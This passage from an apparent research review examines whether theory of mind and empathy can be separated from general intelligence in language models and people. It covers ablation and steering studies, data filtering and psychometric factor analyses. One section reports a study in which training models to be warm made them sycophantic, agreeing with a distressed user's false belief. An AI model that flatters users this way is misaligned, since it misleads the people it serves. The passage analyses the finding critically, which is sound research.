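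This contrast is very clean because only the question differs. Switching off the units it identified would lower a model's theory of mind score from 70% to about 56%, while switching off the least responsive units would lower it to about 68%. This is probably the best evidence so far that some parts of a language model matter particularly for reasoning about minds. But this was also the only one of the eight choices that credibly lowered general language scores, to about 62% for a model starting at 70%.

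Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave 13 of the models reasoning problems that involved no people. In one kind, a text describes several boxes and their contents, and the model has to say what is in a particular box. Performance on this task fell more than on any other, including theory of mind, for most ways of choosing the units. Performance on analogies, such as picking the word that goes with "bird" as "jacket" goes with "clothing", fell less or showed a different pattern.

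So if theory of mind in these models depends on some broader ability, that ability looks more like keeping track of where things are than like abstract reasoning. This fits what happened to Wu's altered models, which lost track of their position in the text. It also means that the choice of test matters when measuring general intelligence. A model with this damage might still do reasonably well on analogies, which are the closest task here to matrix puzzles, but it would struggle with a warehouse inventory, even if the task involved no people.

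### Changing what models say about minds

The experiments so far tried to remove a capacity, but developers more often want to change a propensity, such as a chatbot's readiness to claim that it has feelings. Chatbots usually go through safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests and also seems to make them less likely to attribute minds to things.

In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) tested whether this suppression harms theory of mind. It might, because many psychologists regard seeing minds in machines or the weather as an extension of the ability to see them in people. The researchers had three small models, Llama 3 8B and two versions of Gemma 2, rate from 0 to 10 such things as how much a cheetah experiences emotions or the ocean has consciousness. They then altered the models' internal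 activity, which largely undid the effect of the safety training, and repeated the questions.

Ratings rose by about two points for chatbots, machines, and natural things such as mountains and the wind, by 1.6 for animals, and by only 0.7 for humans. The models also rated themselves higher on consciousness (by 2.1 points), agency (2.9) and having a soul (2.4). Before the change, they attributed less mind to all the nonhuman categories than a sample of 500 Americans did. Afterwards, they attributed more than people did to everything except animals.

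Some of these answers are fragile. Belief in God rose by 2.9 points on average, but it rose by 6 points in the smallest model, 2.8 in Llama, and not at all in the largest. When the smallest model answered without first reasoning step by step, its belief in God didn't change. This kind of questionnaire measures what a model tends to say, so the results aren't evidence about what it experiences.

Theory of mind changed much less. One test has stories about situations such as office politics, with questions about what one character thinks another knows, up to six levels deep. In the second, people move objects between containers and mislead one another about it. The third is closer to ordinary life. For example, Sarah picks up a can of soup that has broken glass in it, and the model has to predict whether she will buy it or report it. The table gives the change in percentage points, with 95%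 intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Test | With step-by-step reasoning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Layered mental states | +2.4 (−5.0 to 9.7) | −3.3 (−10.2 to 3.5) |
| Moved objects and deception | −4.2 (−9.1 to 0.8) | +2.0 (−1.7 to 5.7) |
| Predicting everyday behaviour | +0.8 (−2.4 to 3.9) | +0.3 (−1.4 to 2.1) |
| MMLU | +2.1 (−1.1 to 5.4) | +1.6 (−0.9 to 4.0) |

None of these changes is statistically significant, and Kim and colleagues conclude that theory of mind is separable from the tendency to ascribe minds. But to show that theory of mind stayed the same, they would have had to decide in advance how large a change would matter, say five points, and then find that the whole confidence interval lay within five points of zero. The results on the everyday-behaviour test would meet that standard, but those on the test with moved objects would not, at least with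 step-by-step reasoning, because the data are still compatible with a loss of nine points. The test of layered mental states had only 70 questions, too few to detect a modest change in either direction.

The results have no consistent direction, though. On two of the three theory-of-mind tests, the effect changed sign depending on whether the models reasoned first, as one would expect from noise. Any effect on theory of mind was probably small compared with the shift of two points out of ten in how much mind the models ascribed to chatbots.

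Kim and colleagues found support for the same conclusion by comparing Llama 3 8B's internal representations before and after the training that turns it into a chatbot. After this training, the model's representation of ascribing minds to nonhuman things was more similar to its representation of complying with a harmful request. Its representation of correct answers about what people think did not shift this way. Questions about how durable a robot is did not show the change either, so it didn't come from robots and animals being sensitive subjects.

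They also think the suppression is an accidental result of training against misuse, because the harmful requests they used to study safety training almost never involved the idea that an AI has a mind. But those requests came from public collections, and the companies may well have trained their chatbots directly to deny having feelings.

Either way, this is the clearest case in this section of changing one social tendency while leaving the rest mostly alone. It's also a fairly easy case, because a model can work out what Sarah knows about her soup without holding any view on whether the ocean is conscious. The study didn't measure affective empathy or empathic concern, so it doesn't show that one could suppress either with as little effect on other abilities. The models' low ratings for animals could matter for concern, however. A system that tends to deny that cows feel anything may give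 less weight to their suffering when it advises someone on running a farm.

### Training models to be warm

Developers can also try to add social tendencies. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher did this in a 2025 study whose title states the result, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*. Sycophantic models tell users what they want to hear. Kim and colleagues cite the study as evidence that making a model more empathetic can conflict with making it safe.

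A model can become less reliable without becoming less capable, so this finding does not by itself show that empathy reduces a machine's intelligence. Suppose a user writes that he is heartbroken and that he is sure the earth is flat. A model trained to be warm may agree with him even though it would answer the same question correctly in a geography quiz. In that case the training has changed what the model tends to say without removing its knowledge. To distinguish this from a loss of capability, researchers have to ask the warm model the same questions with and without the emotional context, and also without any hint of what the user believes.

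Warmth is also a way of speaking. Empathic concern would include caring whether the heartbroken man ends up believing something false, and a friend who cared about him would probably correct him at some point. So the study is evidence about training models to sound empathetic, which may reward agreement as a side effect. It is weaker evidence about a machine that aimed at other people's welfare.

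### Leaving social knowledge out of the training data

Wu, Jamaa and Tsvilodub all damaged models that had already learned from human text. Like a stroke in an adult, such damage comes too late to show what the system needed in order to learn. A model trained on data that leave out the relevant material would be the counterpart of a mind that never develops an ability, and Hubinger's STEM AI would have to begin this way.

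Developers already filter training data to keep out some dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. This specialised knowledge is a relatively promising target for a filter because most documents have nothing to do with it, and the ones that do tend to contain unusual words. If developers removed every paper on growing dangerous viruses, nearly all of the world's text would remain, and a model could still learn to write, calculate and argue from it.

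Knowledge of minds is spread across writing on many subjects. A filter could remove novels, advice columns and psychology textbooks, but a maintenance log can also include an entry such as "checked valve 3, thought it was closed". Programmers use code comments to warn each other about likely misunderstandings, and even mathematics textbooks explain why students make common mistakes. A filter that caught all of this would leave very little ordinary prose, and a model trained on what remained might do badly at everything simply because it had learned so little language.

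A less drastic filter could remove only text about false beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that everyday language may offer more evidence about people whose beliefs are true than about people who are mistaken, so the filter might remove most examples of mistakes and still leave most of the text. The resulting model would predict that everyone knows where the keys are. That would be wrong for James, but its predictions about people might be reasonably good for most purposes.

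A fair experiment would need at least three models of the same size. The first would be trained on the full collection of text, and the second on the same collection with the social material removed. The third would be trained on the collection with an equal amount of other text removed, as varied and well written as the social material but with no special connection to minds. If the second model did worse than the third on tasks about false beliefs but equally well on tasks about false photographs, boxes, analogies and mathematics, that would be good evidence that a machine can learn to reason without learning about minds. If the second model also did worse at mathematics, the reason might be that people's mistakes and corrections are useful for learning mathematics, which is close to what Shah suspected about learning to reason from humans.

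The researchers would also have to check that the knowledge stayed out, because a language model can use information in the text it is given even if that information was never in its training data. A few pages of a detective story, pasted in by a user, would give the filtered model some examples of people who are wrong about where things are, and a good enough learner might need only a few examples to pick up the missing knowledge.

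## How many separable social abilities and propensities there are

An engineer who wants to remove one social ability from an agent and leave the rest alone has to know where one ability stops and the next starts. Researchers have looked for these boundaries in test scores, brain damage, brain scans and comparisons of twins, and some have asked experts to draw up a list. Their counts range from one to 34. Dowker and Frye (2025), in *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II*, note that after 40 years of research psychologists still debate whether even theory of mind is a single thing.

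### The arithmetic of factor analysis

If a single ability lies behind six tests, people who do well on one of them should tend to do well on the other five. Factor analysis is a family of methods for finding a smaller number of dimensions that could produce the correlations between tests. In the simplest version, principal component analysis, the first component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across people. The second is the weighted sum that varies most across people, out of those uncorrelated with the first.

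Suppose the scores on each of six tests have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 6. If every pair of tests correlates at r, the first component weights all six equally and has a variance of 1 + 5r, so its share of the total is (1 + 5r)/6. That share is 1.75/6, or about 29%, when r is 0.15, and 3.5/6, or about 58%, when r is 0.5. If some pairs correlate more than others, using the average correlation for r gives the smallest share the first component could have.

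A share of 29% is weaker evidence of a common ability than it may seem, because six uncorrelated tests would give about 17%, with each test accounting for a sixth of the variance. The share also falls as researchers add tests, so twenty tests with the same average correlation of 0.15 would give only 19%.

Nor does the first component reveal how many abilities there are, as these invented cases show.

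| Six tests | Average correlation | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair correlates at 0.5 | 0.50 | 58% | 8% |
| Every pair correlates at 0.15 | 0.15 | 29% | 14% |
| Every pair correlates at 0.2 | 0.20 | 33% | 13% |
| Two sets of three, with 0.5 inside each set and 0 between sets | 0.20 | 33% | 33% |

The bottom two rows have the same average correlation and first component, but one describes a single weak ability that affects all six tests and the other describes two unrelated abilities.

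Many researchers decide how many components to keep by counting those with a variance (or eigenvalue) above 1, which is the variance of a single test. This rule tends to count too many. The eigenvalues always average 1, so at least one is above 1 unless they are all equal, and in any real sample chance will make them unequal even if the tests have nothing in common.

### Weak links among theory-of-mind tests

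Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave a varied set of theory-of-mind tests to preschoolers, schoolchildren and adults. At every age, doing well on one test hardly predicted doing well on another. Among the adults, the correlations between tests ranged from −0.115 to 0.125.

*The theory of mind construct in adulthood* (Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng, 2024) reports only slightly stronger links between tests, although the researchers chose them with more attention to theory. The 207 students picked words to match photographs of eyes, described what moving triangles were doing, and explained characters' remarks in Strange Stories. They also answered questions about nested beliefs, such as whether one character thought that another was wrong about what a third wanted, and rated how easily they saw things from other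 people's points of view.

The ten correlations among these five measures average about 0.12. For five tests, the formula then implies that the first component explains at least 30% of the variance, and the published eigenvalue corresponds to 31%. The strongest correlation, 0.27, was between Strange Stories and nested beliefs. It was still 0.26 after Montgomery and colleagues adjusted for vocabulary, executive functions and social background. The eyes test was almost uncorrelated with the other four (−0.03 to 0.11).

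Some of this weakness comes from random error in the test scores. Reliability is the share of the differences in scores that isn't random error, and for the short eyes test it was only 0.31. Two unreliable tests can't correlate strongly even if they measure the same ability. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For Strange Stories (0.48) and nested beliefs (0.69), this gives 0.27/√(0.48 × 0.69), or about 0.47. Applying it to all ten pairs raises the average correlation from 0.12 to about 0.22, which is still too low to suggest that the five tests measure one ability.

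*Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind* (Yeung, Apperly and Devine, 2024), a review of 273 studies, reports somewhat less discouraging results. It found 75 different measures in use and compared 27 reported correlations among the eight most popular. Of these, 18 were above 0.19, rising to 21 after correction for unreliability. So most of these tests do have some relation to one another, although a correlation of 0.19 means that one test accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the other.

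Yeung and colleagues also found that about half of the tests were too easy for healthy adults in at least one part. The average score was 86% on the faux pas test and 87% on Strange Stories. Scores this high tend to lower correlations, and samples of students from a single university lower them further. The low correlations are therefore weaker evidence for many separate abilities than they appear.

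High correlations can mislead too. In *Predictive context biases binocular rivalry in children and adults*, scores on the eyes test correlated at 0.42 with answers to the Strange Stories about minds, but also at 0.35 with answers to stories about physical events, which require no mindreading. The sample combined 35 children with 54 adults, and the adults did better on the eyes test, so age could explain part of both correlations.

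### What the tests require

A simpler possible reason the tests don't agree is that many of them may not test theory of mind at all. In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, Quesque and Rossetti (2020) examined the classic tests and concluded that someone could pass most of them without representing another person's mental state. In their view, a real test requires people to represent what someone else thinks and to keep it separate from their own view or from the truth. The question about Sally requires this, but the eyes test doesn't, because a student can choose "suspicious" for a pair of narrowed eyes if she has learned which look goes with which word. The moving triangles test doesn't require it either, since a viewer might recognise chasing or coaxing from the pattern of movement.

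If that is right, a low correlation between the eyes test and a false-belief test shows that researchers have been calling two different things "theory of mind", not that theory of mind has two parts.

Their analysis predicts that Strange Stories and nested beliefs should go together, and these had the strongest correlation in Montgomery's study. But the moving triangles correlated with both (0.18 and 0.19) and joined them in the first component, which the analysis does not predict. Montgomery and colleagues suggest that all three tests involve explaining what characters do as a story unfolds. Someone could do this poorly because they have trouble following stories, which would also affect many tasks that don't involve understanding minds. The second component combined the eyes test with the self-ratings, in opposite directions, and the researchers could not interpret it. Its eigenvalue was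 1.03, barely above the cutoff for keeping a component.

### Two factors or three

Studies that add measures of empathy usually find at least two factors, but these often correspond to the type of measure, such as a test or a questionnaire. In *Latent Factor Modeling of Four Schizotypy Dimensions with Theory of Mind*, Bedwell, Compton and colleagues (2014) studied schizotypy, traits in the general population that resemble mild features of schizophrenia. They gave 686 students the eyes test and an empathy questionnaire. A model with separate factors for theory of mind and empathy fitted the data very well (0.987 on an index where 1 is perfect), whereas a one-factor model fitted badly (0.575).

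However, the theory-of-mind factor consisted entirely of the eyes test. Since the method needs at least two measures for each factor, Bedwell and colleagues split the test into its odd and even questions. Two halves of any test, even a spelling test, are bound to have more in common with each other than with a questionnaire. The study does show that performance on the eyes test has little relation to how empathic people say they are (correlations of 0.14 to 0.18).

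Corbera, Wexler and colleagues (2013), in *Factor Structure of Social Cognition in Schizophrenia*, found three factors among nine measures. The first consisted of three performance tests, which covered recognising emotions in videos, interpreting moving shapes and understanding hints. The other six measures were self-reports. Perspective-taking, empathic concern and getting absorbed in fiction formed an "empathy" factor, while alienation, egocentricity and distress at other people's suffering formed a factor for discomfort with others. Cognitive and affective empathy did not separate in this study, because self-reported perspective-taking grouped with empathic concern rather than with the tests of understanding other people.

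The study had only 54 participants, 30 with schizophrenia and 24 without, which is few for nine measures. The patients did worse on the performance tests, and pooling two groups that differ on several tests makes those tests correlate even if they are unrelated within each group.

Two studies that each find three factors may not have found the same three. Corbera and colleagues describe a study by Mancuso and others of 84 patients with schizophrenia, which also found three factors: a tendency to see hostility in others, the detection of simple social cues, and more complex inference. Corbera's group also cites a review of such research, in which studies with a wide variety of measures tended to find many factors and studies with only a few measures found one or two. The number of factors found therefore partly reflects how many kinds of test the researchers used.

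Researchers can also separate theory of mind from empathy by testing whether they predict different behaviour. Lombardi, Di Dio and colleagues (2026), in *Growing decision-making*, gave 94 Italian children ten collectible cards each and asked how many they would give to an unknown child. In one game, the recipient had to accept the offer. In the other, the ultimatum game, the recipient could refuse, leaving both children with nothing. More empathic children gave more in both games. Theory of mind, measured with false-belief stories, predicted giving only in the ultimatum game, where it helps to guess which offers will seem too low.

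The difference between the two games is probably real. Theory of mind correlated at 0.29 with offers in the ultimatum game and at 0.08 with offers in the other game, and a calculation from the published correlations suggests that chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in fifty. But the false-belief stories measured more than insight into other children. Children who did well on them also waited longer for a bigger reward (a correlation of 0.44), which doesn't require understanding anyone else's beliefs. Lombardi and colleagues write in their abstract that waiting was unrelated to theory of mind, but they found a clear link in their regression, even after adjusting for age and performance on matrix puzzles.

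### Damage, brain scans and genes

Brain damage suggests finer divisions among social abilities than test scores do. *Social Cognition Deficits* (Njomboro, 2017) reviews patients who can no longer recognise emotions in faces but otherwise process faces normally. Other patients understand sincere remarks but miss sarcasm, and others make unusual moral judgements although they know the rules as well as anyone.

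Adding these up would be a mistake. Sarcasm is harder to understand than a sincere remark, so people may lose it first just because it takes more mental resources, not because it is a separate ability. Researchers also find more gaps when they give more tests, because each new test can be compared with all the others. Brain damage can also hide divisions. A stroke affects whatever tissue the blocked artery supplies, so two separate abilities that depend on neighbouring tissue will tend to disappear together.

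Brain imaging gives a smaller number. In 2021 Matthias Schurz and colleagues grouped social tasks by how similar their patterns of brain activity were across many published studies, and found three broad groups. Tasks in the first were mainly cognitive, such as reasoning about false beliefs. Tasks in the second were mainly affective, such as seeing someone in pain. Tasks in the third drew on both and included watching moving triangles, which could explain why that task doesn't fit neatly into lists of theory-of-mind tests.

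The groups also contained smaller groups, related to the kind of material people saw and what they had to do with it. This kind of grouping produces a branching tree, so the number of groups depends on the level at which one counts them. Schurz and colleagues compared their result to theories of intelligence that place broad abilities above narrow ones.

The broad split has some anatomical support. *Systematic Review of Gaming and Neuropsychological Assessment of Social Cognition* (Hurel, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues, 2023) links empathy mainly to the anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex, and theory of mind to the medial prefrontal cortex and temporo-parietal junctions. But activity in a region doesn't show that the region is necessary, as G.T.'s case illustrates.

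Twin studies have tried to separate emotional from cognitive empathy by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share only about half of the genes that vary between people. In a 2020 meta-analysis of these studies, Lior Abramson and colleagues estimated that genes account for a little under half of the differences in emotional empathy and about a quarter of the differences in cognitive empathy. The same genes could influence both, with upbringing or measurement error adding more variation to one, so the unequal figures don't show that different genes are involved.

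The genetic correlation would be more useful, since it measures how far the same variants influence both traits. Researchers can estimate it well only for traits on which common variants have a detectable effect. In 2018 Varun Warrier and colleagues found that common variants explained only about 11% of the differences on an empathy questionnaire among some 47,000 people, and about 6% of the differences on the eyes test among nearly 90,000. The questionnaire also mixes cognitive and affective items. Genetic studies therefore haven't yet shown how many separable social abilities and propensities there are, and a gene might in any case affect empathy through something as general as sociability.

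### Lists drawn up by experts

Experts can count social abilities and propensities much faster by dividing the subject into categories. Njomboro describes one scheme with three kinds of process (perceiving, interpreting and regulating), another with four domains and a third with five. Hurel and colleagues use seven components, including aggressive behaviour, and report disagreement about whether understanding oneself belongs on the list.

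The most detailed recent list comes from Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, a test of social intelligence for language models. It has 4 categories, 11 dimensions and 34 facets. The team drew on eight older theories and interviews with ten experts, then had 16 experts rate each component for necessity, relevance and distinctness. Where disagreement remained, a group of five voted on whether to merge components. The team used another round of judgements to weight each dimension, giving, for example, 22% to social understanding and 5% to managing relationships.

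This is a sensible way to make sure that a test covers its subject. It can't show how many abilities an agent could lose separately, because the experts judged whether the ideas were distinct, not whether the abilities were. Driving examiners might agree that 34 manoeuvres are all different, but a driver who went blind would lose the ability to do any of them.

Test scores could show which facets correlate, but Qi and colleagues had only 14 human participants and five language models, far too few to recover 11 dimensions, let alone 34 facets.

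Their results contain an apparent crossover that would be a striking double dissociation in people, but it rests on very few questions. Claude Opus 4.7 got every question on multi-turn conversation right and every question on nonverbal communication wrong, and Qwen3.6-Plus did the reverse. The communication dimension has 12 questions for six facets, so each facet has about two. In one of the nonverbal questions, the answers included bowing at 180 degrees on meeting someone. Claude ranked this second instead of last, perhaps because it took the bow as a sign of respect. A mistake like this is weak evidence that Claude lacks the ability to understand nonverbal communication.

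### What independence would require

For the purpose of removal, abilities are independent if one can change while the others stay the same. Correlations are a poor guide to this. The strength of people's left and right hands correlates highly, yet an accident can ruin one hand and leave the other intact. Skill at chess and skill at tennis may hardly correlate among adults, but a severe enough dementia would end both. Similarly, two social tests may correlate weakly even though both depend on the same mechanism, if that mechanism works well enough in everyone who took them.

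One ability can also depend on another without the reverse being true. In a plausible example from Njomboro, someone usually has to recognise an emotion before responding to it with empathy, so damage to recognition would impair the response, while damage to the response could leave recognition intact. Each pair therefore needs two tests, one in each direction, which would mean 110 tests for eleven dimensions and 1,122 for 34 facets. In a 2017 review of imitation, the perception of human movement, empathy and theory of mind, Francesca Happé, Jennifer Cook and Geoffrey Bird concluded that psychologists were still far from agreeing on which social processes depend on which.

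The table summarizes the evidence for six pairs. "Yes" means at least one study found the change, often in a small sample.

| Pair | First changes, second mostly stays | Second changes, first mostly stays |
|---|---|---|
| Affective empathy and cognitive empathy | Yes, after damage to the inferior frontal gyrus | Yes, after ventromedial damage |
| Caring about a victim and working out thoughts | Yes, in boys with psychopathic tendencies | Yes, in autistic boys |
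| Understanding feelings and following beliefs | Yes, after ventromedial damage | Not shown |
| Taking another's view unprompted and being able to take it | Yes, in psychopathic offenders, unless attention explains it | Not shown |
| Ascribing minds to things and theory of mind | Yes, in language models | Not shown |
| Distress at others' suffering and empathic concern | Perhaps, in the patients of Corbera and colleagues | Not shown |

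In the first two rows, the evidence about feeling and caring comes largely from self-reports, while the evidence about understanding comes from tests. Self-reports and tests barely correlate even when both are about understanding others, so these separations may be partly due to the different methods. A better study would measure feeling and understanding in the same people, and would measure feeling by what they do, such as how much they give up to end someone else's pain.

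For the last pair, Corbera's patients reported more distress than the healthy participants when others suffered, but about as much concern. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in concern. Sharing a feeling is even harder to distinguish from caring about the person feeling it, because many studies, like Campos's meta-analysis, count both as affective empathy. An engineer who wanted a machine that cares about people without sharing their panic would find very little evidence on whether the two are separable in humans, although nothing in the evidence rules it out.

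## How far theory of mind depends on general intelligence in human test scores

IQ helps predict people's scores on theory-of-mind tests, but less closely than it would if theory of mind were just general intelligence applied to people. Most of the measured correlations are closer to what we would expect if theory of mind came from a sealed-off module, in which case IQ might be little help in predicting the scores. What these correlations imply about losing theory of mind depends on what *g* is, which researchers dispute.

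### The eyes test and IQ

Most of the data come from the eyes test. Its designers found no significant correlation with IQ in 2001, and some later researchers assumed there was none. *Eyes and IQ* (Baker, Peterson and colleagues, 2014) combined 77 results from 3,583 people and found an average correlation of 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.29. Many of the original studies had measured IQ without publishing the correlation, so Baker's team asked the researchers for it. This makes it less likely that selective reporting biased the average.

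A correlation of 0.24 means that IQ accounts for about 6% of the differences in scores on the eyes test. Random error in the tests makes this figure too low. *Sty in the Mind's Eye*, a meta-analysis of 61 studies, puts the reliability of the eyes test at 0.73. If IQ tests have a reliability of about 0.9, correcting for the error in both tests raises the correlation to about 0.30.

That is still modest, but the eyes test doesn't correlate much better with other tests of theory of mind. *Sty in the Mind's Eye* gives an uncorrected average correlation of 0.29 with those tests, compared with 0.25 with vocabulary. Someone's eyes score therefore predicts their vocabulary nearly as well as it predicts their score on a different theory-of-mind test. This may be a weakness of the eyes test and not a fact about theory of mind, since people can probably pass it without representing anyone's thoughts.

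Correlations with IQ are broadly similar for tests that involve beliefs and intentions. Crystal Baker and colleagues list studies of healthy people in which IQ correlated at 0.18 and 0.22 with Strange Stories and at 0.24 with the faux pas test. The correlations were higher for two false-belief tasks, at 0.34 and 0.40, but both came from one sample of 69 people that mixed younger and older adults. If the older adults did worse on both the IQ and false-belief tests, age would account for some of the correlation.

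The result also depends on which intelligence test is used. The average correlation with the eyes test was 0.15 for the Wechsler scales, the most widely used IQ tests, and 0.32 for all other tests. Nobody has a good explanation for this difference. More of the Wechsler samples included people with a diagnosis such as autism or schizophrenia (69% compared with 37%), but overall the correlation did not differ significantly between clinical and non-clinical samples.

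### One study with two subtitles

Research that combines several tests finds much higher correlations. In *General Intelligence (g), ACT Scores, and Theory of Mind*, Coyle, Elpers and colleagues (2018) estimated students' *g* from the ACT, an American college admissions exam. The students also took the eyes test and a test based on short stories in which someone may say something tactless. *g* correlated at about 0.34 with each test, and the two tests correlated at 0.27 with each other. But *g* correlated at 0.65 with a theory-of-mind factor, meaning whatever the two tests have in common.

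The 0.65 follows from the two smaller correlations. Suppose the tests draw on a single shared ability, and each correlates with it at λ. The tests then correlate with each other at λ², so λ is √0.27, or about 0.52. If *g* is related to the tests only through this ability, its correlation with either test, 0.34, equals 0.52 times its correlation with the ability. The correlation between *g* and the ability is therefore 0.34/0.52, or about 0.65.

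So *g* accounts for about 42% (0.65²) of the differences in the shared ability. But the shared ability accounts for only 27% of the differences on each test, and *g* for about 12% (0.34²). The other 73% is random error and whatever one test measures and the other doesn't, which may include a good deal of theory of mind.

The published paper has the subtitle "(ACT)*g* Predicts Limited Variance Among Theory of Mind Tests". Its abstract gives the amount as 7%, the share of the variation in one theory-of-mind test that the other predicts (0.27 squared). A few months earlier, the same team, Elpers, Gonzalez and colleagues, had presented the work at a conference as *General Intelligence (g), ACT Scores, and Theory of Mind*, with the subtitle "Not Much More Than *g*".

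The two subtitles are compatible because they address different questions. For the second result, Coyle's team removed *g* from the ACT scores and examined what was left, such as being better at English than one's *g* would predict. This remainder was almost unrelated to theory of mind (less than 0.06 in either direction). The link between the ACT and theory of mind therefore seems to be due to *g*. The phrase "not much more than *g*" describes that link and doesn't imply that theory of mind itself is little more than *g*.

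*The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence* (Navarro, Goring and Conway, 2021), however, cites the study as showing that differences in theory of mind can largely be attributed to general intelligence. *What is theory of mind?* (Navarro, 2022) cites it for the much weaker claim that theory-of-mind tests might be related to general ability. The weaker claim is safer, because *g* did not account for 58% of the differences even in the shared factor.

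All the participants were students, so the figures might be somewhat higher in a broader sample.

### Whether the link is really about language

Navarro and colleagues suspected that language rather than *g* connects ACT scores with theory of mind. Two of the three ACT tests they used, English and Reading, are verbal, and both theory-of-mind tests involve words. Their 278 students with complete results came from a data set that included Coyle's, so the study is partly a reanalysis. When they treated *g* as a common cause of the three ACT scores, it correlated at 0.57 with the theory-of-mind factor. When they treated *g* as a weighted total of the scores, the correlation was 0.56, but nearly all the weight went to the verbal tests. Dropping the mathematics test made no difference. They concluded that language strongly influenced the link.

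However, the method sets the weights so that the total predicts theory of mind as well as possible. A weight near zero means that mathematics adds almost nothing once the English and Reading scores are known, which could happen even if *g* were the only thing that mattered. In these data, the English test is an almost perfect substitute for *g*. Based on the correlations among the three ACT tests, English correlates at 0.95 with what they share, Reading at 0.78 and Mathematics at 0.72. If only *g* linked the ACT to theory of mind, each test's correlation with theory of mind should be roughly proportional to these numbers. The table compares the published correlations with these predicted values.

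| ACT test | Eyes test, published | Eyes test, predicted | Stories, published | Stories, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Reading | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Mathematics | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The correlation for reading is slightly higher than predicted and the one for mathematics slightly lower, as one would expect if language mattered. But the differences are 0.03 or less, and with 278 students each published correlation could easily be off by 0.1. The data therefore fit an explanation based on *g* about as well as one based on language. The battery also had only one non-verbal test, which made it unlikely to separate the two.

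Studies with better non-verbal tests disagree. *The Eyes Test as a Measure of Individual Differences* (Peterson and Miller, 2012) found that adults' scores correlated at 0.49 with verbal IQ but only 0.18 with non-verbal IQ. *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities* (Dowker, Frye and Tsuji, 2023) describes a study of 112 schoolchildren by Anna Maria Rosso and Arianna Riolfo. The children's eyes test scores correlated with their scores on both vocabulary and matrix puzzles, but only the matrix puzzle scores independently predicted eyes test scores.

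In a study of 81 adults by Di Tella and colleagues, the link between intelligence and theory of mind depended on the theory-of-mind test. Matrix scores correlated with the Strange Stories about minds (0.39) but not with the eyes test (0.006), which was related only to verbal reasoning (0.27). This pattern is odd if the stories mainly test language. Matrix scores also had little relation to the control stories about physical events (0.10), so skill at following a story can't easily explain the 0.39 correlation.

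With 81 people, a true correlation of 0.2 could show up as zero, so some of this disagreement is probably due to chance. The pooled results are a better guide. Crystal Baker and colleagues found that scores on the eyes test correlated about equally with verbal tests (0.24 on average) and non-verbal tests (0.25), although they had expected verbal ability to matter more. Language probably explains only part of the link.

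### Twins

Two abilities can correlate because one helps the other, or because something else affects both. If the same genes or upbringing improve both IQ and theory of mind, directly changing one ability need not change the other. Comparing twins can test this, because they share an upbringing and many of their genes. If these shared influences explain the correlation, the twin with the higher IQ in each pair should have no advantage in theory of mind.

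Isaksson, Neufeld and Bölte (2021), in *What's the Link Between Theory of Mind and Other Cognitive Abilities*, tested 311 Swedish twins aged 8 to 36. Many had autism, ADHD or another developmental condition, or had a twin who did. Across the whole sample, IQ correlated with eyes test scores at 0.31. The table shows how many percentage points higher someone with 15 more IQ points is expected to score on the eyes test, converted from the paper's main results, which adjust for age and sex.

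| Comparison | Gain on the eyes test | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Between people in general | 4.0 | 2.5 to 5.5 |
| Between twins in a pair | 3.2 | 0.2 to 6.2 |
| Between identical twins | 4.2 | −1.8 to 10.2 |

The link was 19% weaker within twin pairs, and Isaksson and colleagues conclude that family influences explain part of the link. They may be right, but the evidence is weak, because the drop from 4.0 to 3.2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Random error in the IQ scores would also probably cause some drop. Twins tend to have similar IQs, so error makes up a larger share of the difference between their scores than it does for unrelated people, which weakens any correlation with that difference.

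Identical twins should give the clearest answer, because they share all their genes. The estimate for them was the highest of the three, the opposite of what family influences would produce. But the interval is so wide that the true gain could be zero or twice the estimate. The twin data so far are compatible with shared causes explaining all of the link or none of it.

### Four accounts of *g*

Even a precise correlation wouldn't show how removing theory of mind would affect *g*, because psychologists disagree about why scores on mental tests correlate.

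Spearman himself thought *g* was a common cause, a real property of a person that affects performance on every mental test. A drop in a factory's voltage slows every machine, but unplugging one machine doesn't lower the voltage. Similarly, if theory of mind is one of the abilities that *g* affects, removing it would leave *g* unchanged.

That prediction comes from the direction of the arrows in the model, which run only from *g* to the tests. Test scores don't show whether that direction is correct. Navarro and colleagues note that a model in which *g* predicts theory of mind is equivalent to one in which the two only correlate, so both fit the data equally well. A model in which theory of mind improves *g* would have fitted just as well.

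On the second account, *g* is a formative index, which summarizes test results without causing them, just as a cost-of-living index summarizes prices without causing them. Whether *g* falls when theory of mind is lost then depends on which tests are in the index. Suppose someone scores one standard deviation above average on all ten tests in a battery, two of which are social, and a stroke lowers her social scores to two standard deviations below average. The average of her ten scores drops from 1 to 0.4. If the battery had contained no social tests, it would still be 1. Both averages are correct, but neither gives any information about her reasoning beyond the scores used to calculate it.

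Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway, who also worked on the study with Navarro, proposed process overlap theory in 2016. It also treats *g* as a summary, but it explains why the tests correlate. Every test draws on several mental processes. Some are specific to one kind of material, and others are general, such as keeping information in mind or ignoring distractions. Tests correlate because they share processes, and the general ones are used in more tests than the specific ones.

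In a simplified version, a matrix test and a false-belief test might each use ten independent processes that contribute equally to the score. If three of the ten are the same, the tests correlate at 3/10, or 0.3, which is about what researchers find. The other seven processes in the false-belief test could disappear without any effect on matrix puzzles. If one of the shared three disappeared, performance would suffer on both tests, and on many others. (Kovacs and Conway don't think that processes simply add up. In their theory, a weak general process can act as a bottleneck that good specific ones can't make up for.)

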